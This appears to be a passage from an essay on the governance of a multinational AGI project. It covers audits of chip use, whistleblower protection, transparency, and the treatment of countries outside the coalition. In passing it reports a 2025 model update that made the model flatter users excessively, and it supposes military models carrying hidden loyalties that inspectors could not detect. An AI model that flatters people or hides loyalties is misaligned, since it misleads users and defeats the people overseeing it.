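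Inspectors in an AGI project should therefore be able to visit any of its data centres without asking permission, choose their own tests and report to all the members at once. They would also need to look for secret projects elsewhere in the member countries, and governments might resist that far more strongly.

Auditors could also look for the same abuses by comparing the hours every chip ran with the jobs the board had approved. A hidden training run would show up as hours that no approved job explained. The comparison would have to be very precise. The European Court of Auditors estimated that 3.6% of EU spending in 2024 did not comply with the rules. In a project with a million chips, the same error rate would leave 36,000 chips unaccounted for, more than the JUPITER supercomputer has.

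Audits can also fail because nobody above the auditors acts on them. In the 1990s the United Nations created the Oil-for-Food Programme so that Iraq, then under sanctions, could sell oil to pay for food and other essentials. Buchanan and Keohane report that Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil and that more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. They considered the most serious charge to be that the UN's supervisors did not follow the organization's own accountability procedures. An AGI project's auditors should be able to publish their findings without the board's approval, so that parliaments would know if the board did nothing.

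#### A published specification

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish specifications for their models, so outsiders can compare these with what the models actually do. In April 2025, an update made one of OpenAI's models flatter users excessively, contrary to the company's specification. After users complained, OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

That problem was easy to notice because millions of people used the model. Much less is public about systems with few users, and Anthropic says its constitution does not fully apply to some models it trains for specialised purposes. A coalition might likewise publish the rules for its civilian AI and keep the rules for its military AI secret. Citizens could not then read the rules that would matter most in a coup. The founders could at least publish every constraint that the military versions must obey, including the ban on loyalty to one country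 or person.

#### Whistleblowers and secrecy

Employees may be the only people who know that something is wrong. The UN has had a policy to protect whistleblowers since 2005, but it did little to help Anders Kompass, a UN human rights official. In 2014 he gave French authorities a confidential report of soldiers sexually abusing children in the Central African Republic. The UN suspended him in 2015 and did not clear him of misconduct until 2016.

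Because an organisation is poorly placed to protect people who embarrass it, employees of an AGI project could take their concerns outside it, to a committee with security clearance in any member's parliament. An American engineer who distrusted Washington could go to the Canadian committee, and if the project fired her for it, an independent tribunal could order it to give her job back. The drawback is that nine committees would hear very dangerous secrets.

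Politicians can examine secret work and still report on it publicly, as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee does. Its members see classified material and publish reports with the sensitive parts removed. But the prime minister has considerable control over publication. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, before a general election, and the public didn't see it until July 2020.

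The project could avoid such delays by committing to fixed publication dates and letting the inspectors settle disputes over what to remove. It would have good reason to conceal its security measures and methods for training dangerous models, but much less reason to conceal how each government voted or how much compute went to each purpose. The board could still negotiate in private, because governments may take harder positions when people are watching, as Buchanan and Keohane accept.

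They also argue that outsiders should be suspicious if the project keeps refusing to show its inspectors what they ask for. A buyer can likewise reasonably assume that something is wrong with a used car if the seller won't let a mechanic examine it.

### The people outside the coalition

About 7.5 billion people live outside the nine founding countries. Many democrats believe that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, because nobody else understands a person's interests as well as she does, or cares about them as much. Grant and Keohane object that this principle covers too many people, since it would entitle anyone who buys petrol to take part in OPEC's decisions. They add that a global democracy would need a global public, and in surveys from the 1990s only 15% of people identified mainly with their continent or the world.

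The petrol example is less convincing for AGI. OPEC affects drivers but does not give them orders, whereas the coalition would limit what AI other countries could train and punish them if they disobeyed. Those countries would have a claim to a say in the rules they had to follow, even if they had no general right to take part in decisions that affected them.

Giving every government a vote would not always give its people a say. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on to an international body. Their argument is a good reason not to count North Korea's consent as the consent of North Koreans, but it doesn't justify leaving out India, Brazil or Indonesia, which hold competitive national elections.

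India alone has nearly twice as many people as the nine founders. It could buy shares later, but only 23% of the shares would be for sale, and India would need about 52% of all the votes to have as many per person as the founders other than the United States. Many countries already have little influence over AI. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a few states participate continuously and actively in the most important international work on governing it.

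#### What they would receive

Under Forethought's design note, countries in good standing would together hold 10% of the equity, with half of it divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. Suppose that every country outside the founding nine qualified, that none bought additional shares, and that the project made $1 trillion a year in profit. Each country would get about $270 million a year from the equal half. That would be about $27,000 for each of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people, but less than 20 cents for each Indian.

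| Where a person lives | Share of a $1 trillion annual profit, per person |
|---|---|
| United States | About $1,500 |
| Other founding countries | About $360 |
| India | About $7 |

Only the founders would have paid for their shares, which explains some of the difference. A government might also keep the money. An autocrat, for example, could spend his country's full share on his police.

Access to AI could be worth much more than the profits. In his main text, MacAskill proposes giving these countries cheap but restricted access. His draft treaty would only let them buy access to the models the project chooses to make available, without specifying a price. Ho and colleagues warned that a joint project might be unable to share its most useful systems widely because people could also use them to do harm. They also doubted that poor societies could make full use of advanced AI without better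 infrastructure and education.

Countries in good standing could also trade in AI-related products. Their promised "fair share" of newly valuable resources might eventually be worth more than the other benefits, but the draft does not define the term, so the members could apparently decide what it means.

#### Exclusion from AI trade

The project would bar any country not in good standing from AI-related trade. At first this might mean little more than a ban on buying chips and models. As AI came to design or make most goods, the same rule could become an almost complete embargo without anyone voting for one.

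It would also punish people who had done nothing wrong. If a government secretly trained a model above the limit, its citizens could lose access to medicines that AI had discovered. The UN created the Oil-for-Food Programme because its sanctions on Iraq had put ordinary people at risk of malnutrition. An AGI treaty would need exemptions for food, medicine and disaster relief from the start. Without them, the project could easily violate the basic rights that Buchanan and Keohane expect a legitimate institution to respect.

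The members would decide which countries were in good standing, even in disputes where they had an interest. A founder could accuse a rival of a cyberattack, vote to end its good standing and gain from its exclusion. An independent tribunal would be a fairer judge, and an accused country should be able to see the evidence and keep its benefits until the tribunal ruled.

#### Whether anyone could rely on the promise of sovereignty

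MacAskill's design note lists the members' promise to respect other countries' sovereignty among the benefits of good standing. On a literal reading, a country that lost good standing would also lose its protection from attack. The founders should make the promise independent of good standing, since a country might have little reason to give up its own AGI project if a disputed vote could remove that protection.

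Even an unconditional promise might not hold. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A country that gave up frontier AI in return for a similar promise could not quickly catch up if the promise were broken, because it would be years behind and short of chips.

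Grant and Keohane write that people who want to hold the powerful to account "need power themselves". They found that outsiders could do little to a very powerful state except damage its reputation and relations with its peers. France and Germany opposed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and denied that it was legitimate, but could not prevent it. Similarly, if the United States used AGI against a non-member, Canada and Japan might sincerely object but be unable to stop it.

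The promise would be more credible if other countries kept some means of defending themselves. The project could give them AI for detecting cyberattacks and epidemics, to run on their own computers, before it built anything much stronger. The project could not easily take these tools back, though they might become obsolete.

A few non-members could also help control the project's chips. For example, a large training run might need approval from two of five outside countries, as well as from the founders. If the chips enforced this rule, the outside countries could stop the project before it became strong enough to ignore them. But they might also use this power to demand money or delay urgent safety work. The United States would probably accept the arrangement only if it greatly feared what those countries would do otherwise.

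A less demanding option would be to have the model specification forbid the AI to help attack or overthrow foreign governments, and to let experts from non-member countries test whether it complied. Those experts would find it as hard to detect hidden loyalties as allied inspectors would. The rule would also need an exception for defence, so that the AI could help a member repel an invasion.

#### Could benefits take the place of a vote?

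Some people outside the coalition might happily trade a tiny vote for cheap medicine and a higher income, which could matter far more to their families. Even if the 10% of shares reserved for countries in good standing carried votes, an American would still have about 115 times as much voting power as an average person in those countries.

But people without votes have little protection if the benefits stop. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Alaskans could at least respond at the next election, which Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore full dividends. He has not fully kept that promise, but politicians who cut the dividend still had to face the voters who received it. Countries in good standing would have no equivalent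 vote.

They could have some influence without voting. Both of Keohane's papers recommend adapting the "notice and comment" procedures that many governments use to make regulations. The project could publish proposed changes to the specification, let anyone in the world comment, and explain why it had accepted or rejected the main objections. This would help mostly when the project had overlooked something, and would do little if the members understood the objections and did not care.

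People harmed by the project could also bring complaints, as they can at the World Bank, whose Inspection Panel investigates whether the Bank has followed its own policies. In 2000, after the panel criticised a plan to resettle about 58,000 farmers in western China, the Bank's directors declined to approve the plan without further changes. China withdrew its loan request and paid for the resettlement itself. The panel had kept the Bank to its rules, but it had no power over a government that did not need the Bank's money.

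### Is this domination?

The philosopher Philip Pettit calls a person dominated if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time. On this view, the coalition could treat everyone outside it generously and still dominate them. The United States could likewise dominate the smaller founders, even while treating them generously, if it could overcome the project's safeguards.

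MacAskill defends the arrangement, without claiming that it is fair, on the grounds that the probable alternative is "a single nation calling all of the shots". The founders' votes and vetoes might not protect Nigeria or Brazil, but abusing those countries would probably be harder for nine governments, which would have to agree on it, than for one. Lefkowitz (2016) gives this defence some philosophical support in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, arguing that an international institution can have some legitimacy because of the good it does, even if it is undemocratic and people did not agree to it in fair conditions.

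The reply is strongest for small founding countries. New Zealand, for example, cannot stop the United States from building AGI, so a weak veto may be the best it can get. Countries outside the coalition might also prefer it to an American monopoly, which would give them a reason not to sabotage it.

The argument that fairer arrangements are infeasible is much weaker when the United States makes it, since sharing control with India or Brazil is infeasible largely because Washington would refuse. If a powerful country's refusal is enough to rule out every fairer arrangement, that country can make almost any terms look legitimate by rejecting the alternatives. Buchanan and Keohane argue that tyrannies should not be able to veto a valuable institution's legitimacy. By similar reasoning, the strongest democracy should not be able to decide alone which alternatives count as feasible.

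The comparison also fails if regulated private development or a delay is still possible, because the coalition would then be creating much of the power that it promised to share. Even if the coalition is better than one-state rule, people could have good reason to tolerate it for a while without having a duty to obey it. Its claim to legitimacy would be stronger if it used the interim period to bring in large democracies such as India, and if it did not build superintelligence until those countries had a real share in the decision.
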